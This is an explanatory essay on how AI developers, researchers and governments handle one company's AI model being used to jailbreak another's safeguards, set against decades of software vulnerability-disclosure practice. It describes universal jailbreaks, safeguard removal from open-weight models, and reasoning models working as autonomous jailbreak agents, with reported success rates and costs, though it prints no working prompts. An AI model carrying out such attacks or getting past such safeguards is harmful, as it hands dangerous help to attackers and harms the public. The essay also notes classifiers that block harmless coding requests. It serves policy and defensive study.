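# Norms for Using One Developer's AI to Attack Another Developer's Safeguards

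## What does it mean for one developer's AI to attack another's safeguards?

The most capable AI models, called frontier models, can write software, explain laboratory chemistry and find security flaws in other people's code. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, do not want to give all of that help to everyone, so they add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. People have been getting past safeguards since the first chatbots went on sale, but an attacker can now hand much of the work to another AI model, often one made by a competitor of the company under attack. Developers, researchers and governments have not agreed on whether a person may do this, whom that person must tell, or what may be published afterwards.

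### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They add classifiers, separate AI systems that check the model's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. They also review past account activity for patterns of misuse and restrict customers whose use concerns them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of misuse for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists much the same safeguards for its Astra model, which also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this approach defence-in-depth. Any one layer will sometimes fail, and the others limit the damage.

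Classifiers block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones, partly because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. A request to find flaws in a program, for example, may come from its owner or from someone who wants to break into it. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this buffer a safety margin. The margin annoys users and makes claims to have broken the model harder to assess, since an attack may get past the classifiers but reach only material that Anthropic blocked out of caution.

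A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards without changing the model. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Definitions of "universal" vary, so two people can agree on what a jailbreak does but disagree about whether it is universal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a single domain, such as cyberattacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the term when the same added text works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a universal jailbreak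 in practical terms, as a recipe that gets a user through a harmful project requiring many exchanges with the model, which a one-off toxic answer would not do.

All of this assumes that the attacker uses the model through its developer's public service, where the attacker can send requests and read the answers, and the developer can monitor the traffic, close the account and fix the weakness. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, is in a very different position. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker can alter them until the model no longer refuses. This is safeguard removal, and it doesn't require a jailbreak.

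AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains why few safeguards still work once a model's weights are published. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to the model. Refusal training stays in the downloaded copy, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. This also limits what safeguards on closed models can achieve, because the best open-weight models AISI had tested by July 2026 were only four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. On those figures, a good safeguard on a closed model gives defenders only months to prepare.

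### The parties

Four parties have a stake when one developer's model attacks another's safeguards, and they may not all owe each other the same things.

The developer of the attacking model decides which requests it refuses. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also detect an attack as it develops and stop it. The developer can't detect or stop an attack that uses a private copy of an open-weight model.

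The person directing the attack chooses the target, decides whether to ask permission, and ends up with whatever the work produces. Existing rules mostly address this person, through the usage policies that customers accept when they open an account.

The target developer is normally the only one who can repair a closed model. It also has a reason to play down what it hears. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that developers like to advertise models that withstood outside attack, so admitting to a universal jailbreak costs them reputation. (Both men find jailbreaks for a living or close to it: Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. They want better treatment for people like them, which does not make the observation wrong.)

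The public takes no part in the decision but bears the harm from misuse. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism on terrorists' use of AI, counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, with links to more than 70 deaths. Some of those attackers may not have needed a jailbreak, so the cases don't measure the harm jailbreaks do. When the organisation put harmful requests to 27 models without a jailbreak, around a third of the answers gave real assistance. Repairs to safeguards also affect the public. The classifier that Anthropic trained after a reported bypass of Fable 5 also blocks more harmless requests from people writing and debugging ordinary code.

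### Who attacks whom

The clearest case is an independent researcher using one company's model to attack another's. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used models from DeepSeek, Google, xAI and Alibaba to attack nine widely used target models. For 68 of 70 harmful test requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer rated at the highest level of harm, though some targets resisted far better than others. More broadly, they found that jailbreaking, which used to take expert knowledge or complicated tools, can now be done cheaply by people with neither, using an off-the-shelf reasoning model.

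In the other configurations, the attacker may be a person, an AI model, or a combination of the two. These configurations belong together because an AI model can take over the attacker's work in any of them without changing the relations between the parties.

A company's staff may test a rival's product. According to Anthropic, for example, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Such staff have the skills and computing budget of a large AI company, but their employer also competes with the rival for some of the same customers.

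Rival developers may agree to test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models, and both published their findings (OpenAI, 2025).

A government institute can test any developer's system if the developer cooperates. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute does this to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers strengthen their systems. Developers take part voluntarily and give the institute much more access than any customer gets. For work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with certain safeguards removed. Anthropic has a similar arrangement and values governments for knowledge that AI companies mostly lack, such as in intelligence analysis. These attacks, which the developer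 has requested, are probably the most informed it will face.

Some attackers are criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks, and reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. They do not say that these groups had an AI model build the jailbreaks. But if Hagendorff and colleagues are right that jailbreaking is getting easier, such groups could get by with less training.

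### Why people do it in good faith

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Nobody should trust a defence until capable people have tried hard to break it. Anthropic says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that it wants to work with its partners to find the major ones before malicious users do. OpenAI runs automated attackers against its own models and credits them with improving its protection against universal jailbreaks. It is uncontroversial for a company to attack its own product. The argument for letting outsiders do it is that the company knows how it built the defence, tends to look for weaknesses where it expects them, and has a product to sell.

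FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four developers' models and estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was under $300 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. A customer or regulator could not have learned of this gap from the four companies separately, because developers had mostly described their safeguards by comparing a new model with their own previous one.

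Even so, a safeguard's success against one attacker is weak evidence that it will withstand the next. Five days after FAR.AI published those results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. The two findings are compatible because FAR.AI said its results covered only the attacks it ran. CNAS describes a similar pattern over a longer period. In January 2026, an Anthropic defence withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming with no universal jailbreak found. AISI developed a stronger attack method in February, and in April it found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

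AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the effort required has changed a great deal. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the newer one took more than seven hours. He attributes the improvement to deliberate spending on safeguards, not to the models becoming more intelligent. The improvement is also uneven. On one model, it took around five hours to get past the safeguards on biological weapons requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because the developer had focused on biology. If Davies is right that money and attention make the difference, a developer needs to know where its defences are weak, and having people attack them is a good way to find out.

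### Why it worries people

A finished attack works for anyone who obtains it, whatever the researcher intended. Anthropic, with input from industry partners, has published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, and one of its four components is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak can score zero on that component if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential, while one that is already public gets the highest score. Publishing a technique therefore makes it more dangerous, even when the technique and the target model stay the same.

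How much a jailbreak matters depends on uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the model's help beyond what other available tools already allow. If every cheap model on the market will give the same answer, a jailbreak that extracts it from an expensive one changes very little. Good-faith researchers make this argument when they publish, as do target developers when they want to call a finding minor. Either may be correct in a given case, but outsiders often cannot check without seeing the attack.

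Some universal jailbreaks can also work on models from several companies, so a researcher testing one developer's safeguards may end up with a tool against other developers who know nothing about it.

A company also has a commercial motive to break a competitor's safeguards, because it learns where the competitor is weak and may win customers when the news gets out. The stakes can be large. Fable 5 was unavailable to every customer from 12 June to 1 July 2026 because of a dispute over a reported jailbreak whose severity CNAS described as still contested. A commercial motive gives the target developer an easy reason to dismiss a rival's finding, even though the finding may be true and the rival may be the only party with both the skill and the inclination to look. Individuals can profit too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that without legitimate and well-paid ways to report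 a jailbreak, a malicious finder may sell it on a black market.

### Permission, disclosure and publication

Three questions come up in every one of these configurations.

Permission concerns who may carry out the attack. Anthropic explains that Fable 5 blocks much of the everyday work of security professionals because an honest security test and a crime can look identical to the model, and the difference lies in who is testing and whether anyone authorised it. When one developer's model attacks another's safeguards, both the target developer and the maker of the attacking model could give authorisation. A researcher might have it from only one of them, and many have it from neither. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that merely probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies. A safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith, may not protect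 these researchers, because developers often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer one.

Disclosure concerns whom the attacker must tell, and how soon. The target developer is the obvious party to tell. Other developers also have a claim to know if the same jailbreak works on their models, and a government may too if the jailbreak unlocks something dangerous enough. The developer of the attacking model is easy to forget, but Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that developers need to stop their models from serving as jailbreak agents, and a developer can hardly do that if nobody tells it when one has.

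Researchers already differ in how much of an attack they publish. Hagendorff and colleagues published their success rates but withheld the instructions they gave the attacking models, the test requests and the conversations. They share these with researchers on reasonable request. FAR.AI published prices, a classification of techniques and excerpts from real jailbreaks, but withheld some of its attacks. Releasing the full working code lets every developer and critic check the claim, but it also gives the code to the people the safeguards were meant to stop.

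## What rules does computer security follow for flaws in other people's products?

People who find flaws in ordinary software have long faced the same choices about permission, disclosure and publication. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, their practices have evolved over about 40 years and have often shortened the time between finding a flaw and repairing it. Most of these practices are customs and company policies, not laws. They set out what the finder and the vendor (the company or volunteer project that makes the software) owe each other.

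### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

Vendors at first preferred to keep flaws secret, reasoning that attackers couldn't use flaws they didn't know about. In November 1988, the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, disabled a large part of the early internet. The US government responded by funding a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called CERT/CC. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the centre accepts reports of flaws, coordinates repairs among the affected vendors and publishes advisories once the repairs are available.

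In its early years CERT/CC set no deadline, so vendors could ignore reports without consequence. Some researchers lost patience and turned to full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw at once, often with working attack code. The Bugtraq mailing list, started in 1993, became the best-known place to do this. These researchers argued that criminals might already know of the flaw, that users deserved a chance to protect themselves, and that only public embarrassment made vendors act. But full disclosure left every user exposed until the vendor fixed the flaw.

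Google's experience suggests that the researchers were right about incentives. For more than a decade before Google set deadlines, its staff let vendors decide the timing. Project Zero (2019), Google's team that looks for security flaws, recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Google is defending its own later policy here, but its account fits the earlier complaints of full-disclosure advocates.

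Coordinated disclosure is the compromise, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and the details become public only after an embargo. The term covers two different arrangements. Either the vendor decides when the embargo ends, or the finder sets a date at the start and publishes then whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC switched to the second arrangement in 2000, with a 45-day deadline, and most of the argument in 2026 is about how long such a deadline should be.

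The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives vulnerability reports from outsiders and issues advisories. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work inside the company, from assessing a report to testing the repair. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote both, argues in Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026) that most organisations have neglected this internal work for decades. Staffing a team to act on reports is much harder than opening a mailbox to receive them.

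Bug bounties developed alongside these rules. The browser company Netscape offered one in 1995, and Moussouris later created the first bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. A bounty gives the finder a reason to go to the vendor instead of a criminal buyer, and it lets the vendor attach conditions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who found that bounties increasingly require non-disclosure agreements, which can silence a finder permanently, whereas an embargo would have lasted a few months. AI developers have copied these stricter bounties.

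### One disclosure, step by step

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is a convenient example because it includes most of the steps in detail. It covers flaws that Anthropic's models find in other people's software, and its current deadlines apply to reports sent on or after 1 January 2027.

Whoever finds a flaw first makes sure that it is real. Anthropic passes many of its models' findings to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one and rate its severity. By 2 November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed about 94% of them. The confirmed flaws include some that somebody had already reported and some that the maintainers will probably never bother to fix.

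*Private report.* The finder sends the vendor a technical description and, ideally, a suggested repair. The public may learn that a report exists but not what it says. Since July 2025, as Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero has named the vendor, the product and the filing date within about a week of reporting. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, a string of characters that reveals none of the details but lets anyone check later that the company has not altered them.

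*Acknowledgement.* The vendor confirms receipt and says whether it agrees. If it doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and the deadline keeps running. If they disagree about severity, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer. If a vendor says it won't fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details, reasoning that there is no need to keep them secret if the vendor sees no security problem.

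During an embargo, the finder and the vendor keep the flaw secret while the vendor works on a fix. Anthropic allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with 14 more on request if the vendor is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the period drops to seven days, because secrecy then mostly keeps victims from learning about it.

To fix a flaw, the vendor writes a patch, tests it and releases it. The people who found the flaw often help, and Project Zero says it has caught first attempts that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch is released before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. If there is no patch by the deadline, Anthropic publishes anyway, and users must protect themselves some other way, such as by switching off the affected feature.

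An advisory is a public notice that tells users which versions are affected and what to do, usually with an identifier from the shared catalogue known as CVE. Some maintainers ship a fix without issuing an advisory. If the vendor stays silent, the finder or the coordinator can write one.

A security advisory customarily credits the person who found the flaw. Credit may be the only reward for finders who work without pay or a bounty, and a vendor who withholds it gives them less reason to wait before publishing the next flaw. When a vendor has not replied, finders credit themselves in their own write-up.

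Vendors can also respond to a report with legal threats. An article in Lawfare argues that these threats make honest researchers hesitate while malicious ones carry on, and that the delay does more harm now that AI has sped up the search for flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that overreaching with legal threats or breaking good-faith commitments can also backfire on vendors, and cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft flaws.

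### Flaws that several vendors share

Much software contains code from somewhere else, so one flaw can affect dozens of products. If one vendor patches first, attackers can study the patch and use it to attack the other vendors' products. To prevent this, a coordinator such as CERT/CC usually tells all the affected vendors under one embargo and has them publish on the same day. Project Zero made one of its few deadline exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that affected chips from several makers and stayed under embargo for 216 days.

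By default, Project Zero does not share its reports of flaws with third parties, even affected organisations, because it has seen such sharing cause leaks, slow down patches and lead to arbitrary decisions about who gets to know. However, companies further down the supply chain may not hear of a fix in time. Willis calls this delay the upstream patch gap. For example, a chip maker may have repaired its driver, but the phone maker has not yet passed the repair on to its customers. Project Zero publishes early notices to alert such companies without telling attackers where to look.

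Many organisations package Linux for users, and their security teams share private mailing lists that limit embargoes to 14 days. A flaw may not stay secret that long. In spring 2026 a researcher negotiated a five-day embargo with the Linux distributors for a flaw called Dirty Frag. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, third parties who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours.

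### Project Zero and its rivals

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for serious flaws in widely used software, whoever makes it. The team examines competitors' products and publishes what it finds, which makes it the closest precedent for one AI developer attacking another's safeguards.

Project Zero has changed its rules several times but has always kept a 90-day deadline. From 2021, a vendor that fixed a flaw in time got a further 30 days before the details came out. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a simpler rule on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report, regardless of when or whether the vendor patches the flaw. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the seven-day limit for flaws under active attack and allows exceptions where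 publication would probably cause very wide harm that a delay would help prevent. The team has granted exceptions five times in 12 years.

Vendors mostly meet the deadline. Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under it by July 2025 and disclosed 95 of them before users had a patch. The team also says that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own figures, and vendors had other reasons to improve over that period, but a deadline that vendors meet more than 95% of the time does not seem unreasonable.

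A 30-day limit will be harder to meet. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 closed reports from 2026 as of 3 November. The median fix took 42 days, and only 19 of the 57 came within 30. The maintainers of FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, resolved four reports in four days or less each, while the chip designer Imagination took between 84 and 101 days on each of its four. All of them were working to a 90-day limit, so we can't tell from these figures how fast they could be under a shorter one.

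#### Accusations of self-interest

In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to fix it in its monthly update, although Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, wrote that the decision felt like a "gotcha", and that what was right for Google was not always right for customers. Project Zero had also published unfixed Apple flaws around that time. Google kept the deadline but softened it. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that the team would now wait up to 14 extra days if the vendor had already scheduled a patch, and that deadlines would no longer fall on weekends or holidays. A new rule removed the grace period in 2026.

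Google's commercial interest was more obvious in its dispute with Epic Games. In August 2018 Epic released the Android version of its game Fortnite through its own website, so Google's app store earned no commission. A Google engineer found that other apps on a phone could exploit a flaw in Epic's installer to install malicious software. Epic issued a fix within about two days and asked Google to wait 90 days before publishing the details. Google published them a week after the fix, citing its standard practice for flaws that a vendor has already patched. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, called this irresponsible because many players had not yet updated, and accused Google of using the flaw to create bad publicity for a game that had bypassed its store.

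Google says it applies the same disclosure deadlines to every company, including itself. Project Zero says that it normally gives Google's product teams no early access to reports about other companies' software, and that it reports flaws in Google's own products through the same channels an outsider would use. The public record gives this some support, since five of the six reports that were past their deadline and still unfixed in early November 2026 concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones.

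A fixed deadline still leaves researchers free to choose their targets. On the same date, 33 of the 44 reports still within their deadline concerned Apple, Google's main rival in phones. One innocent explanation is that spyware makers prize iPhone flaws, so a team that wants to protect people would look for them. But nobody outside Google can tell from the list how the team picks its targets, and a company that wanted to embarrass a rival could do so while following every rule on timing.

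Critics of deadlines also object that publishing an unfixed flaw helps criminals. Project Zero traditionally replied that it makes little difference, because turning one of its reports into a practical attack takes a lot of extra work, and anyone skilled enough to do that work could find other flaws. That argument was plausible when the work needed scarce experts, but AI has made it much less plausible.

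### The strain of 2026

AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software, and the people who repair software can't keep up. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. According to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws in July 2026, a monthly record.

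Large companies can hire more people to fix flaws, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic's public dashboard shows that by 22 May 2026 the company had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 97. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 to 680 projects, which had patched 629. The share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a patch had tripled to nearly 4,500. That backlog somewhat overstates the danger, because Anthropic sent more than half of the reports without the outside firms' check and some may be false alarms. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company says it agrees on a pace with each project before sending it a large batch.

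Attackers have the same tools, so a secret flaw is less likely to stay secret. A second person with a similar model may find it during the embargo, as happened with Dirty Frag. A patch also now reveals the flaw almost immediately. The Decoder describes a case in which AI turned a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes, a job that used to take experienced engineers days. Project Zero used to allow 30 days for installing a patch, on the assumption that attackers would need some of that time to work out what the patch had changed. Silvanovich argues that this assumption no longer holds and that the extra month gave users a false sense of secrecy.

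Leaks also do more damage under these conditions. In October 2026, news leaked that PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, was about to fix serious flaws. According to an account on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the project brought its release forward by a day, and one of the firms that had reported the flaws then accidentally published a video of its attack. The leak contained no technical details, but the video helped others build their own attacks sooner.

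### How long should the deadline be?

Some maintainers would drop embargoes for flaws that AI finds. Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, raised the idea in April 2026 on a mailing list for open-source security. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover such a flaw, which would make working on it in secret pointless. Dahlman (2026), replying in the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, thought this was too simple. A flaw that someone found with a small model on a home computer is easy to find again, but one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing may not be. He added that dropping the embargo would not produce any more fixes and would turn every report into an emergency. In the same thread, Holt (2026), who maintains a small project, pointed out that people may not be scanning obscure software. He did not expect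 a 90-day embargo, but a few days would let him test a fix before releasing it.

The large finders have chosen shorter deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that 90 days made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months, but that the company now sees more cases of other people independently finding the same flaws. It cut the deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. It will still negotiate longer periods where a quick repair is impossible, as with critical infrastructure or a flaw in an internet standard. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, and *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not say what deadline applies to those.

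Google is moving to the same deadline more slowly, because the vendors it consulted objected to a sudden change. They worried mainly that users would suffer if Project Zero published flaws while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also feared that staff would fix the flaws with the closest deadlines before more dangerous ones, and that some vendors would decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich accepts that delaying publication still protects users in the short term, though less than it did.

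The two companies disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Anthropic gives lesser flaws an extra 15 days, which lets a maintainer with a long queue fix the worst ones first. Project Zero gives every flaw the same period, arguing that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how soon an attacker will find it. That is true, but a maintainer who can't fix everything in a month still has to choose what to fix first, and a uniform deadline doesn't help with that. Project Zero can use the simpler rule partly because it reports only flaws with substantial security impact.

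By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 policy for flaws in other people's software sets no deadline by default and favours private cooperation with the vendor, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI's New Approach to Third-Party Vulnerabilities*. A vendor could therefore receive reports of the same flaw from three AI companies on three different schedules. In practice the shortest schedule would apply, since Project Zero's policy is to release details as soon as somebody else has made them public.

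Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues that disclosure has been too fragmented and reactive (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*). She emphasizes repair, and wants governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams to coordinate large-scale patching nationally and internationally and to keep investing in automated repair. Her approach suits the backlog on Anthropic's dashboard better than a shorter deadline does, because a maintainer with 50 unread reports will not read them faster when the limit drops from 90 days to 30.

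A patch protects only the people who install it, even if the vendor releases it quickly. According to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which Luta Security cites, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches in 2025, up from about 5% in 2023. In the great majority of those cases, the vendor had already released a patch and the victim had not applied it.

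## Do the same rules fit AI safeguards?

Coordinated disclosure works for ordinary software because the vendor can usually find and fix the flaw without much disruption to users. It also works because the finder can usually prove the flaw exists without hurting anyone, and the two sides can usually agree that it is a flaw. None of these conditions is certain when the flaw is a jailbreak.

### Finding the flaw and fixing it

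A typical software flaw is in particular lines of code. For example, a programmer might forget to check the length of an input, and the patch would add that check. Anyone can then run the attack on the old and new versions to see whether the patch works.

Training gives a model a general tendency to help and a tendency to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing such a request so that the model doesn't refuse, and no programmer wrote a line of code that causes this. CSET compared existing disclosure policies with typical flaws in machine-learning systems and found that these flaws are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws, but can be easy to exploit. Patches often fix only part of the flaw, and they can be expensive or make the system work worse.

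The dispute over Fable 5 illustrates that drawback. Anthropic shared the White House's report on the jailbreak with Katie Moussouris, who says the company is not paying her. In a passage Willison quotes, she argues that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, like those people make every day to find, fix and test flaws in their own code. She thinks nobody could remove the model's ability to answer such requests without making it worse at fixing bugs. The classifier Anthropic later trained did block harmless coding requests more often, which fits her argument.

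Outsiders also find it hard to confirm that a fix worked. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states, because its behaviour is probabilistic. Users of a hosted model can't see which version they are using, and once the company changes something, nobody outside can reproduce the original problem.

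Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers overstate these difficulties. They write that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. Google has said that it doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

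Tests by FAR.AI, Gleave's own organisation, give them some support. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard containing only defences that developers already use, so companies with weaker defences could copy those with stronger ones. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on its successor. Some jailbreaks may last because nobody has tried to fix them.

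I think both sides can be right, because a developer can block a particular technique without removing the tendency behind it. A classifier is separate from the model, so a developer can quickly retrain it on the reported attack without changing the model. Somebody will then find another attack, so Google's point is a good reason to expect the problem to persist. But it is a poor reason to refuse reports, because an embargo only has to last until the developer has blocked the reported technique.

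Hosted models even have an advantage over ordinary software. Users don't have to install anything, because a developer that improves a classifier on its own servers protects against the attack everywhere at once. The extra weeks that software finders sometimes allow for installing a patch serve no purpose here. (Weights that people have already downloaded are another matter, since no developer can recall them.)

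### One jailbreak, several companies

When software products share a flaw, they normally share code, so a coordinator can work out whom to warn. A jailbreak for one company's AI model may work on a competitor's even though the companies don't share model weights. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that worked directly on frontier systems. An attacker can therefore practise jailbreaks on a private copy of an open-weight model, which no developer monitors.

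No list of components shows which other companies someone who finds a jailbreak should warn. The finder has to either try the jailbreak on each company's model, which probably violates that company's usage policy, or leave the testing to someone who is allowed to do it.

The timing also differs because an attacker can't download a hosted classifier and study it like a software patch, so the companies don't all have to make their repairs on the same day. The danger comes when the finder publishes. If the embargo ends once the first developer has made its repair, the write-up would show attackers how to get past the other developers' safeguards.

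### When the proof is dangerous

Someone who finds a software flaw can often demonstrate it harmlessly, for example by making the target machine open its calculator. But the best proof that a jailbreak works is the model's answer. If the request was about chemical weapons, that answer may be dangerous to anyone who reads it, and someone could steal it and use it. Barton-Cooper redacted such evidence when he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. Redaction makes a report safer to send but harder to assess, because the recipient needs to know whether the instructions would have worked, and few people are qualified to judge.

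This also changes what should happen when the embargo ends. In software, the finder then publishes full technical details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful outputs and full prompts permanently confidential, even after a repair, and let researchers describe their work only in general terms.

### What counts as a flaw?

The organisation that runs the CVE catalogue defines a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit to damage a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many jailbreaks don't obviously damage any of these. The attacker steals no data and the service keeps running, but the model's output has helped to hurt a third party who may never have used the model.

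One alternative is to call something a flaw when the model does what its developer meant to prevent, but developers' intentions are complicated. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing attack code, but not benign uses, such as debugging. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, often fall within the safety margin, so it is unclear whether answering one counts as a flaw.

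Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but is happy for it to find the rest. An answer that counts as a safeguard failure in June could therefore be acceptable by December if a competitor has released a model that can find the same flaw.

Cattell and colleagues add that everybody expects models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. Developers consider some other failures unacceptable even once. Jailbreaks range from eliciting a rude joke to getting help with a biological weapon, and a rule that treats them all alike will either leave the developer with too many trivial reports or miss the serious ones.

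### Two proposals for adapting the rules

CSET would keep the usual process but have people expect less from patches. It wants disclosures to emphasise ways to reduce the damage and to inform a system's users as well as its vendor. Because vendors often can't or won't fix these systems, users will have to make more security decisions themselves, as they do when they keep running a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports. Many systems also adapt to each customer, so a flaw in one customer's copy may be absent from another's.

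This advice suits a company that has built a product on somebody else's model, because the company can add its own filters or restrict what the product does. It suits jailbreaks of a public chatbot less well, because the user may be the attacker and the people at risk can't protect themselves by reading an advisory.

CSET also recommends that disclosures include working exploits more often, because defenders need them to check their own systems and attackers can make little use of them outside the laboratory. It mentions lighting conditions and redundant sensors, so it seems to have been thinking of cameras and other physical systems. An exploit for a chatbot is often just text that anyone can copy, so I don't think the recommendation applies to chatbots.

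Cattell and colleagues propose larger changes, which they call coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer sets out in an extended model card, the document that describes a model and its uses. *Intent* covers what the system is for and how well it should perform, with numbers where possible. *Scope* covers its limits, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year.

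A finder then submits the inputs, the outputs and an argument that they violate the card. The vendor checks whether the evidence supports the report and whether the card covers the behaviour. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may see confidential data that the vendor would not show the finder. Once the vendor or the panel accepts a report, an automatic test reruns the examples on later versions of the model. Such a test would have caught the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek's new model.

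I think the panel is the most useful part for jailbreaks. When a software vendor rejects a report, the finder's only recourse is to publish, and the threat of publishing gives the finder some power. A responsible person can't carry out that threat if the finding shows how to get an AI's help with a nerve agent, but they can still appeal to the panel.

The weak part is the model card, because the developer writes it and can avoid breaking any promises by making none. One of Cattell and colleagues' example scope statements is for a language model with no protections, and it would rule out reports of some kinds of attack. They do propose a clause that brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, whatever the card says. That would help with a model that many people use for medical advice, for example, but the worst misuses are too rare to qualify.

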